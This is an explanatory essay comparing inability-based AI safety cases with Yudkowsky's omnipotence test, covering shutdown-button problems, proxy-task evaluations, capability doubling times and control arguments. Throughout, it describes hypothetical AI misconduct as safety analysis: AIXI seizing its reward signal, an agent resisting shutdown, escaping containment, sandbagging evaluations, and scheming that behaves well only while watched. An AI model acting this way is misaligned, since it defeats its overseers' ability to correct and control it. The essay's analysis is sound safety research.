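# Do arguments from an AI's inability conflict with designing as if it could do anything?

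## What do the omnipotence test and an inability argument each say?

The omnipotence test is a proposed design standard under which an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should stay safe, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome. In an inability argument, a developer defends using or releasing an AI system by arguing that it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed.

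The omnipotence test came out of theoretical work in the mid-2010s on how people might design a machine more intelligent than themselves. Inability arguments arose in the 2020s, when companies that trained large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing) had to explain why each new model was safe enough to release.

### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) set out the test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry on Arbital, a website that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. The entry is short and was last edited on 1 April 2016. Arbital ended in 2017, and in early 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved its public pages to the LessWrong site (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

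In the omnipotence test, we imagine that an AI "suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent", so that it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. We then consider whether the code it is running now would lead to bad outcomes. If it would, Yudkowsky asks why anyone wrote a program that in some sense wanted to hurt them and was held back only by a lack of knowledge and power.

An AI can meet the standard by remaining aligned under these imaginary conditions, by at least not causing a catastrophe, or by failing safely. The last option makes the test less demanding than its name suggests. Yudkowsky grants that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, or even safely, but a system could still pass if it noticed that something very odd had happened to its abilities and suspended itself to disk.

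The entry then turns the thought experiment into a policy for developers. If they can predict that an agent meant to act in the real world might behave destructively when given unlimited power, even though it could have stopped to ask its user, they should treat that behaviour as a bug. The experiment is impossible to run, but developers need only reason about what their program would do. "Bug" has its usual programming sense of a defect to fix, however unlikely the conditions that would trigger it. Rocket engineers, for example, would fix code that crashes under a rare alignment of planets.

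What an agent does depends on how it ranks possible outcomes and which of them it can reach. Ordinarily, it picks the highest-ranked outcome that it knows how to bring about. The omnipotence test supposes that every outcome is reachable, so the agent's choice depends only on its ranking. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, if a design fails this test, the agent prefers some outcomes to every outcome people would find acceptable, and it may look for ways to bring them about.

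The same page discusses a system that illustrates the problem, though not as a worked example of the test. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical specification of a general-purpose agent that maximises a numerical reward signal. No real computer could run it in full. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Another researcher, Nick Hay, pointed out that the agent could collect far more reward by seizing the signal. An agent of this type with few options would obey its makers, because obedience is the best source of reward within its reach, but with unlimited options it would take over. Its ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, so its good behaviour while it is weak reveals little about that ranking.

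Yudkowsky wrote about this pattern well before the Arbital entry. In a 2008 passage that *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, he described an AI that responds to smiling faces and works well during development, but covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces once it is smarter than its programmers.

Yudkowsky's main reason for the test is that a safety argument should never use guesses about what an advanced AI cannot find out or do as load-bearing premises. A premise is load-bearing if the whole argument fails when it is false. It is hard to become extremely confident that an advanced agent's power will stay below some level, or that it will take at least some minimum time to react.

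Programmers might plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This works only if no gain comes faster than a person can react. There may be good evidence for that, for example if every past gain has taken more than a day. Yudkowsky would still want a different design, in which the AI itself detects any new capability that nobody has vetted and waits until a programmer approves its use. The speed of the gain then no longer matters, because the pause doesn't depend on a person reacting in time.

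He calls estimating what an AI can do a reasonable project, but he cares about when designers use the estimates. Designers first assume that every outside precaution will fail, and build an agent that stays harmless or fails safely regardless of what it learns or becomes able to do. They then assume that this design has failed, and add precautions that would prevent total catastrophe as long as the agent's powers are realistic. Estimates of ability belong only at the second stage, where they can help designers decide, for instance, how thoroughly to shield a computer from outside communication.

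In the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a participant whom another commenter calls Paul questioned whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems must remain safe even if one subsystem becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and he did not expect large gaps in power to open up unnoticed in normal operation. He also addressed the argument that if a design fails once the gap is large enough, one can always ask why anybody should trust the real gap to be small enough. He did not find this compelling where people can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be. The reply in the thread was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down.

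Paul's point is serious, but a bound on ability can support a safety argument only if someone can state the bound and show that the system stays within it. A developer who makes an inability argument has to establish that people can do both for real AI systems.

### The non-adversarial principle

The omnipotence test is a special case of Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which is that an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) should be designed never to come into conflict with its human operators. In practice, this means never building a computation that tries to do harm and then trying to stop it.

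Suppose that an AI has an off-switch. Under the principle, designers should work on making the AI want the switch to exist before they work on defending the switch against the AI. Similarly, if the AI is not ready to act on the internet, designers should first look for a design that would not try to do anything there even if it got access, and only then leave the network cable unplugged.

The argument for this ordering treats an AI that chooses actions as a search through possible strategies for one that gets the result it is after. If the AI wants to reach the internet and its makers have cut the connection, their safety depends on that search finding nothing. They can block only the escape routes they anticipate, and a possibly superhuman search might find one that no human has thought of. On this view, it would be better not to run the search at all.

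Outside precautions are still useful as fallbacks. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells, even though no operating plan calls for a meltdown. Likewise, developers would be wise to keep an untested AI off the network, while designing it as though a connection might appear at any moment. If the AI did try to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

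This is much easier to state than to carry out, as a simple shutdown button shows. The AI has to want the button to exist and want to be suspended when somebody presses it, without wanting to influence whether anyone does. But an AI told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a capable search for ways to fetch coffee will tend to find ways of staying on. Adding a goal of having a shutdown button creates another problem, because the AI then wants a button that nobody ever presses. The Arbital page therefore treats implementing the principle as a major open problem. The omnipotence test has the same difficulty, since it gives designers a goal but no general method for achieving it.

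### Safety cases

A company with a finished model needs reasons that it can give now, and it can present them as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in the particular setting where people will use it. The practice emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a product was safe by following fixed design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

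Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch for an AI system, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results and reports by outside experts who have tried to make the system misbehave. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must prepare a new case once the system improves by more than that. A safety case therefore holds for a stated setting and time, whereas the omnipotence test imagines the system without any of the limits a setting might impose.

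Critics warn that a safety case can create false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, but add that most practitioners consider them effective.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a safety case could contain into four kinds and illustrates them with the task of explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond.

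In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. The room needs no lock, because the infant could not take the diamond however the room was arranged. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, meaning that outside restrictions prevent a capable system from causing a catastrophe.

In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but does not steal. The developer claims that a system able to cause a catastrophe would not do so, because it reliably behaves as intended. Of the four kinds, this one is closest in spirit to the omnipotence test, since it concerns what a system does when it is able to cause harm. The evidence is how the system behaves in a wide range of tests. Clymer and colleagues warn that conditions in use may differ from those in testing, and that a rare input no tester tried may set off disastrous behaviour.

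In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. The advisers' judgments must be at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and people must have grounds to believe that the advisers report them honestly. This requires first making a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, trustworthiness, and finally deference as AI systems become more powerful. In 2024 they judged that existing systems seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any environment where they might plausibly end up. Buhl and colleagues also used an inability argument in their sketch of a safety case for a current system, but did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

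GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a plain example, which Clymer and colleagues also use. It could continue a text in passable prose but often lost track of the subject after a few paragraphs. Anyone could download it and run it without supervision. It was nowhere near able to plan an attack or keep itself running on the internet, so people could conclude that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe without studying its aims or guarding its servers. For stronger models the conclusion is less obvious, and developers support it by showing that the model fails at safe tasks chosen to stand in for the dangerous ones.

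Like Yudkowsky's approach, an inability argument removes the outside restrictions before asking whether the system is safe. The remaining restriction is the system's own weakness. The developer doesn't need to claim anything about what the system would do if it were stronger. In the analogy, the diamond is equally safe today whether the infant grows up to be honest or a thief.

An inability argument bases the case for safety on a limit to what the AI can do. Under the omnipotence test, designers may not rely on any such limit for safety.

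## How is it argued that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe?

Developers cannot safely let a model try to build a biological weapon, so they have to infer from safer tests whether it could. Clymer and colleagues break this inference into six premises.

1. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) has identified strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the system.
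2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window (the period for which people will use it), even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
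6. The red team can compete with real attackers, and with the system itself, at finding strategies.

The main premise is that any system that fails a certain task is also unable to carry out a particular catastrophic strategy. If this system fails the task, it follows that it can't carry out the strategy. The remaining premises extend that conclusion to strategies nobody listed, and from the day of the test to the whole deployment window.

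### What breaks if a premise is false

If the red team overlooks a strategy, no proxy task represents it, so the model could fail every test and still be able to carry out that strategy. Clymer and colleagues assume that red teams will miss some strategies, so the argument also needs the claim that the team is about as inventive as its opponents. To defend that claim, developers would have to work out who might want to cause a catastrophe, how motivated those people would be and what resources they would have.

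Attackers may also find better scaffolding, which is software built around a model to help it plan, use tools or check its work. The AI system might also think of a strategy that no human considered. Developers could test how well the system plans and argue from the results that this is unlikely. That argument is reasonable for a model that plans poorly, but much harder to defend for one that plans better than the red team. Arbital's warning that people can block only the escape routes they anticipate applies to the second kind of model.

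Clymer and colleagues give the example of terrorists who ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for a biological weapon. As a proxy task, developers could check whether the system correctly answers more than half of a set of questions about weapon development. An AI system might also earn money and copy itself across the internet until it has built up large funds. As a proxy for this, developers could check whether it can use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

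The inference works only if the dangerous act requires the ability that the proxy task tests. A model that can't get through the sign-up pages of one marketplace might earn money on another, and a model that answers 45 per cent of the weapons questions correctly might supply the one step that a particular terrorist is missing. Developers therefore have a reason to choose easy proxy tasks, because failure at an easy task rules out more.

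A demonstration is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure is ambiguous. The model might have done much better with a carefully worded prompt, and a more advanced one might underperform on purpose. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model on the proxy tasks before concluding that it lacks the ability. Members of the red team do the tasks themselves, and the developer fine-tunes the model on records of their work. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after this training better evidence than failure after reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts. Under reinforcement learning, a model that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from, so its failure to improve is weaker evidence.

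If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability the model has, the test understates what the model can do, and the rest of the argument relies on that underestimate. This might happen because the model can succeed in a way that the human demonstrations don't show, or because there are too few demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers did not understand well when fine-tuning brings out a model's abilities.

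A system could also become dangerous after its release. A model that keeps learning from its users might use hundreds of conversations with biology professors to work out missing steps in making a biological weapon. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can train it further to help make such a weapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer either keep testing the model after release, so that it can withdraw the model if necessary, or forecast how much the model could improve and show that it would still be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

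An inability argument must not rely on restrictions, so it is awkward for one to rely on withdrawing the model. A developer can withdraw a model only if nobody else has a copy, and keeping others from getting a copy is a restriction. To argue from weakness alone, a developer has to show that the system will stay too weak whatever people do with it.

Testing one system at a time may also miss what many systems can do together. Clymer and colleagues warn that a large group of AI systems might develop a biological weapon by sharing insights, even if none could do it alone. They add that standard tests may be impractical for thousands of systems at once.

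### A worked example from cybersecurity

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the whole argument as it applies to one danger, the use of an AI system in cyberattacks. The group came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template is for developers to fill in, so it contains no results for a real model. It divides a broad claim about safety into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence.

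The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet reliably compare test results with a numerical threshold. They then divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, developers write risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system is dangerous in this respect if it lets that person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, a more capable class of attacker. Developers need to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

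The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to score because the player either finds the string or doesn't. One set of exercises tests whether the player can find weaknesses, and another tests whether the player can exploit them. To learn which scores would be worrying, developers would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. They could also ask specialists to estimate how these groups would do.

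The developer then tests the system on the exercises, which it can attempt alone, with some human oversight, or by assisting people. The argument rests on results such as the system scoring no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. If the results are similar in every set-up, and the evaluators can show that they tried hard enough to get the system's best performance, the developer can argue that the system can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level and that this risk model is therefore no cause for concern. If the same holds for the other risk models, the developer can conclude that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

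Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the risk models may leave them out. A company keen to release its system may choose exercises the system does badly on. A hostile state may hold private data about software weaknesses and could train the model better than the evaluators did. For this last problem, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that somewhat better performance in the real world does not immediately mean danger.

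Novel attacks need a different treatment, because nobody can design a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on developers to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if they find one, and take the system offline in an emergency. This is a plan for what to do if the system turns out to be strong enough to cause a catastrophe, not evidence that it is too weak. As Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, the plan fails if harm comes faster than the people monitoring the system can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Yudkowsky's objection to the pause button also applies here.

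Another limitation is that each claim in the template is either true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident of some claims than of others. For example, suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of the six premises of an inability argument, and the premises are independent. The probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5 per cent, which leaves about a 26.5 per cent chance that at least one is false.

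A system may be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless is faulty, so that figure is not the probability of a catastrophe. But Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. To meet that threshold, even if there were no risk when all six premises hold, the developer would need to be confident that a catastrophe occurs in fewer than about one in 265 cases where a premise is false. The six premises alone give no grounds for this confidence.

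### The margin of safety

Developers can get some of that confidence from the margin of safety, which is the distance between what a system can do now and what it would need to do to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, if the danger is that a system carries out a cyberattack on a real target by itself, developers can give it a series of simpler tasks and find the hardest one it can complete. Developers can argue that a system is too weak whether it narrowly fails these tasks or fails much easier ones, but the weaker system leaves much more room for mistakes in testing and for later improvement.

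Task length is one way to put a number on the margin. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains the method. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks. It then works out the task length at which a given AI model would succeed half the time, and calls this the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they double at regular intervals. If the trend continues, the time until a new model can do dangerous tasks is

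doubling time × log₂(length of the dangerous tasks ÷ length of the tasks that today's best model can do).

If the dangerous tasks are four times as long as those the best model can do, the margin is gone after the length models can manage doubles twice. Estimates of the doubling time vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months, so the margin would last about eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months based on METR's software results, or 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which would use up the margin in about six months.

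AISI also ran its own cybersecurity tests, measuring the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate the margin would last more than nine months, but two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

| Doubling time | Basis | How long a fourfold margin lasts | Margin needed to last one year |
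|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | about 6 months | about 17 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent trend | about 8 months | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024 | about 9 months | about 6 times |
| 196 days | METR, all models since 2019 | about 13 months | about 4 times |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the published doubling times. They illustrate how a margin shrinks and do not forecast when any system will become dangerous.

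The doubling times describe successive new models, so they indicate how long a developer could keep making the same argument about its newest model. A model already in use improves only through better scaffolding, further training or more computing power, but these can make a large difference. AISI got stronger results from a later version of Claude Mythos Preview than from the one it tested earlier. It also found that in its simulated attacks on company networks, models would probably still improve beyond a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Its time-horizon tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. The margin a developer measures on a small token budget may be much smaller for an attacker with a large one.

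Task length is also only a rough stand-in for danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Models do worse on messier work. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every shorter task and no longer ones. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. A model might handle a dangerous task unusually well, and an attacker who can try many times may not need a success rate of 50 per cent.

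The measurements are uncertain. On the LessWrong forum, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If such an error affected only the estimate of what the model can do, a margin that seemed to last eight months at a four-month doubling time could last about three months or about thirteen.

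The trend may also change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If task length also grew twice as fast, a margin that looked like eight months on the older trend would last about four. The public cannot check this finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

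The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such trends overstate what AI can do outside benchmarks. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If dangerous acts are as messy as real research, margins would last longer than the table suggests. But a developer making a safety argument can't safely assume this, because some harmful tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, are fairly close to the tidy exercises that models do well.

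To measure a margin, developers also need tasks that their models fail. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the limit on tokens, so those tasks could not show the limit of its ability. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

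### Why the argument works best for weak systems

Clymer and colleagues rate each kind of safety argument on how practical it is, how strong it can be and how far it extends to more powerful systems. They give the top rating for strength to tests of dangerous abilities, which inability arguments are based on. This rating means that the argument could on its own bring the risk of catastrophe down to an acceptable level. But they say the developer must demonstrate a large margin of safety, because better scaffolding might otherwise make the system dangerous after release.

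They also rate the argument as practical, since developers can write and run the tests without new research. But it might take significant research to work out exactly when fine-tuning reveals a model's full ability.

They give inability arguments their lowest rating for scalability, which they judge by asking whether an argument would still work for systems that can automate at least half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the world's ten largest economies. They think a system that useful would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself financially and copying itself on the internet. Because the skills that make a system useful overlap with those that make it dangerous, a developer that makes its system more useful tends to reduce its own margin of safety.

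This overlap explains why Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, then to trustworthiness, and eventually to deference. A control argument is similar to an inability argument. The red team again looks for the best strategies and tests whether the system can carry them out, but with restrictions such as monitoring in place. The developer then only has to show that the system is too weak to get past those restrictions, even if it could cause a catastrophe without them.

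The form of the conclusion changes as well. With an inability argument, a developer can say that no attempt would succeed. With a control argument, it may have to estimate how often one would. Clymer and colleagues give a simple formula for a developer that shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one attempting to cause a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

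P(success) ÷ [P(caught) + P(success)].

Suppose that out of every 100 attempts, one succeeds, the developer catches 50, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the system keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, the chance of a catastrophe is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Clymer and colleagues caution that attempts are not independent, because a system that fails without being caught may learn how the safeguards work.

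Developers turn to trustworthiness arguments once a system is strong enough to get around the restrictions. Arguments from deference come last, when AI systems and their surroundings have become too complex for people to judge directly. Developers don't have to switch all at once, since a safety case can rely on inability for one danger and on control for another.

Buhl and colleagues agree that inability arguments are unlikely to remain the main support for safety cases, because systems will eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous abilities if progress continues. They add that the methods for making the other arguments are much less mature, and that developers will need them just when systems are more capable and could do more harm. Checking whether developers have made this shift would mean looking at their safety reports from 2025 and 2026.

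### Criticism from safety engineering

Some safety engineering specialists think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of its method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, make this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their main complaint is that researchers concentrate on the moment of release. In engineering, a safety case starts with a system's design and continues until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers instead treat a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at the end of development.

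Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft. Engineers test aircraft parts before release, for example by simulating bird strikes. But an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough to show that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the cyber template, which bases its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence without explaining why that evidence supports the claim. In the same branch of the template, the developer's plan to respond takes the place of a test of ability.

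Clymer and colleagues recommended that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. This would give reviewers a better chance of noticing a strategy that the red team had missed. The idea came from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

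The criticism of focusing on release applies more strongly to some authors than to others. Clymer and colleagues explicitly say that they concentrate on deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers start drafting the safety case while still designing the system and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues credit them for this but consider the discussion too brief.

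An aircraft engineer can calculate in advance how much load a wing will bear, but AI developers rely heavily on final tests because they have no such calculation to show that a model will be unable to plan a cyberattack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers train an AI model on vast amounts of data and discover afterwards what it can do. Its abilities can then change with further training or new scaffolding.

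Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from engineering will be hard to apply to AI systems. They point instead to choices developers make before release, such as changing the training data or methods to limit what a model learns about weapons. These choices can't remove the danger completely, because the training data is too large to clean perfectly. But a record of them would strengthen an inability argument by giving a reason, before any tests were run, to expect the model to fail the proxy tasks.

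## If a system is too weak to do harm, does it matter what it would do with unlimited power?

An inability argument concerns what a model can do, while the omnipotence test concerns what it would do with unlimited power. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite verdicts, because they apply different standards.

### Attempts and successes

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe on purpose during the deployment window. The model would have to make an attempt, and the attempt would have to succeed, so

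P(deliberate catastrophe) = P(attempts) × P(succeeds, given an attempt).

P(attempts) is the chance that the model tries at least once during the window, and P(succeeds, given an attempt) is the chance that its efforts over that time succeed. The formula leaves out accidents and attacks by people who use the model as a tool.

A developer making an inability argument shows that an AI's attempt to do harm would have only a tiny chance of success, and can then assume that the AI is certain to try. Designers using the omnipotence test assume that any attempt would succeed, because an omnipotent AI gets whatever outcome it chooses, so they need the chance of an attempt to be tiny. An AI that notices its strange new powers and suspends itself has not made an attempt.

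Clymer and colleagues suggest an acceptable risk of 0.1 per cent. If a developer uses this threshold and can show that either probability is below it, the overall risk is below it too, because multiplying by the other probability cannot increase the result.

An invented model has a 0.2 chance of attempting harm and a 0.0005 chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent, which is a tenth of the threshold. Even if the model were certain to try, the risk would be only 0.05 per cent. But it fails the omnipotence test badly, because with unlimited power the risk would be 20 per cent.

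The developer now trains a stronger model by the same methods. It is just as likely as the old one to make an attempt, but an attempt would succeed one time in ten. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, which is twenty times the threshold. To get back under the threshold without weakening the model, the developer would have to cut the chance of an attempt from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent, which it never had to learn to do while its models were weak.

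The stronger model may also be more likely to make an attempt. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use a formula with one more factor. By scheming they mean that an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They multiply

P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will).

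For attempts that take the form of scheming, the first two factors multiply to give P(attempts). Perhaps the weak model's 0.2 was 0.25 × 0.8. It would then be low partly because the model probably couldn't scheme, though it very likely would if it could. If its successor can certainly scheme and has the same inclination, the risk is 1 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent.

Attempts could also become more common if a weak AI is holding back. Balesni and colleagues describe scheming systems that behave well while someone is watching and act on their real goals when detection is unlikely or the gain is worth the risk. Such a system would make few attempts while it expected to fail, just as AIXI would obey its makers for as long as obedience was its best source of reward. The omnipotence test therefore depends on how likely the AI would be to make an attempt *if it could succeed*, and developers can't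 infer that from a weak model's behaviour.

Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of estimating these probabilities would very likely give badly calibrated numbers. They use the formula to organise their reasoning, and the invented figures here are for the same purpose.

The threshold also varies with the severity of the outcome. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths, billions of dollars in damage, or anything worse, and they want regulators to accept only much lower probabilities for the worst outcomes, such as humanity losing all power over its future. If the acceptable probability for an outcome that bad were 0.001 per cent, even the weak model's 0.01 per cent would be ten times too high. More capable systems can also cause worse outcomes, so the acceptable probability may fall as the chance of success rises.

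### Would it, and could it?

Leaving the numbers aside, there are four combinations of what a system would do with unlimited power and what it could do now.

| Would it cause a catastrophe with unlimited power? | Could it cause one now? | Inability argument | Omnipotence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Available | Pass |
| No | Yes | Unavailable: the developer needs a trustworthiness or control argument | Pass |
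| Yes | No | Available | Fail |
| Yes | Yes | Unavailable: only a control argument could justify running it | Fail |

In the third row, an inability argument conflicts directly with designing as if the system could do anything. In the story of the robber and the diamond, this row corresponds to the infant who will grow up to be a thief. The second row corresponds to an honest adult who could take the diamond. An inability argument can't show that such a system is safe, but that doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

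A developer rarely knows which row its model is in, and an inability argument doesn't require it to know. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science of showing that a model is aligned too immature to support a core argument in a safety case. A developer that can show only that its model is weak therefore has to admit that the model might be in either the first row or the third. Yudkowsky would not accept that ignorance as a defence. In the Arbital entry, he argues that if designers can't be sure a system would behave reliably with unlimited power, this is a sign of a more general flaw, just as a failure they can predict would be.

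A system that passes the omnipotence test may still be unsafe today. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. With perfect knowledge, it takes only actions that those people would approve of. With less ability, it predicts them wrongly, and if its method stacks many predicted people together, the errors can multiply until the system pursues what looks like a random goal. Its developers would need another argument for its safety until its predictions became good enough. An inability argument would work if the system was also too weak to cause a catastrophe during that time.

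Garrabrant calls this a failure of robustness to scaling down. His "robustness to scaling up", which is close to the omnipotence test, requires that a design's safety not depend on the AI being too weak to do harm. One way to check is to imagine that the AI fully maximises whatever it optimises for. The commenter adamShimi restated scaling up as the question of whether a design breaks at the limit of perfect optimisation, and scaling down as the question of whether it works only at that limit.

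### Running a model and building on its design

Much of the apparent conflict goes away when a developer decides separately whether this model may run now and whether its design is sound enough to build on.

Clymer and colleagues say that a developer should need a new assessment to extend the deployment window, just as companies in other industries have to renew their safety certificates. An inability argument therefore holds only for a limited time. The omnipotence test is a standard for designs, which outlast individual models. A new model built in the same way may well have its predecessor's inclinations, but it won't be as weak.

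A developer can consistently conclude that its model may run and that nobody should build a stronger one in the same way. In the invented example, both conclusions are correct. It would be a mistake to treat the 0.01 per cent as evidence that the design is good and discover otherwise only after building the successor.

Garrabrant takes a similar position. He is very worried by any plan that depends on an AI's limits, because he thinks AI is still early on an S-shaped curve of capability, with large gains to come quickly. He therefore expects people to build the scaled-up versions. But he also thinks that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and take care not to push them too far. He asks that they recognise they are relying on such systems.

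A developer can meet that request by stating which gain in ability would invalidate its argument. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* described designs for a question-answering AI that stay safe at any scale, but only as long as the AI's box holds. The commenter valued knowing exactly where a failure would come from.

Separating the two questions does not resolve the conflict about the present model. A developer might know, or have good reason to suspect, that its model would cause a catastrophe if it were stronger, and run it anyway because it is weak. Yudkowsky's policy forbids this even if nobody ever builds a successor, because he wants developers to treat the predicted behaviour as a bug in the current program.

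A safety case doesn't always have to answer this question. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind a commitment Anthropic made in 2023 to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. On this reasoning, AI systems are likely to be safe if either they can't replicate by themselves or their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough. Neither condition is about what the systems would do if they were free and able to do harm.

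### The rocket that explodes when planets align

Yudkowsky's case against running a system that would do harm if it had the power starts with a rocket whose engines would explode under a rare alignment of planets. NASA engineers who found this bug wouldn't reassure each other that the alignment isn't due for a hundred years, because code that handled the general case correctly would not fail in this one.

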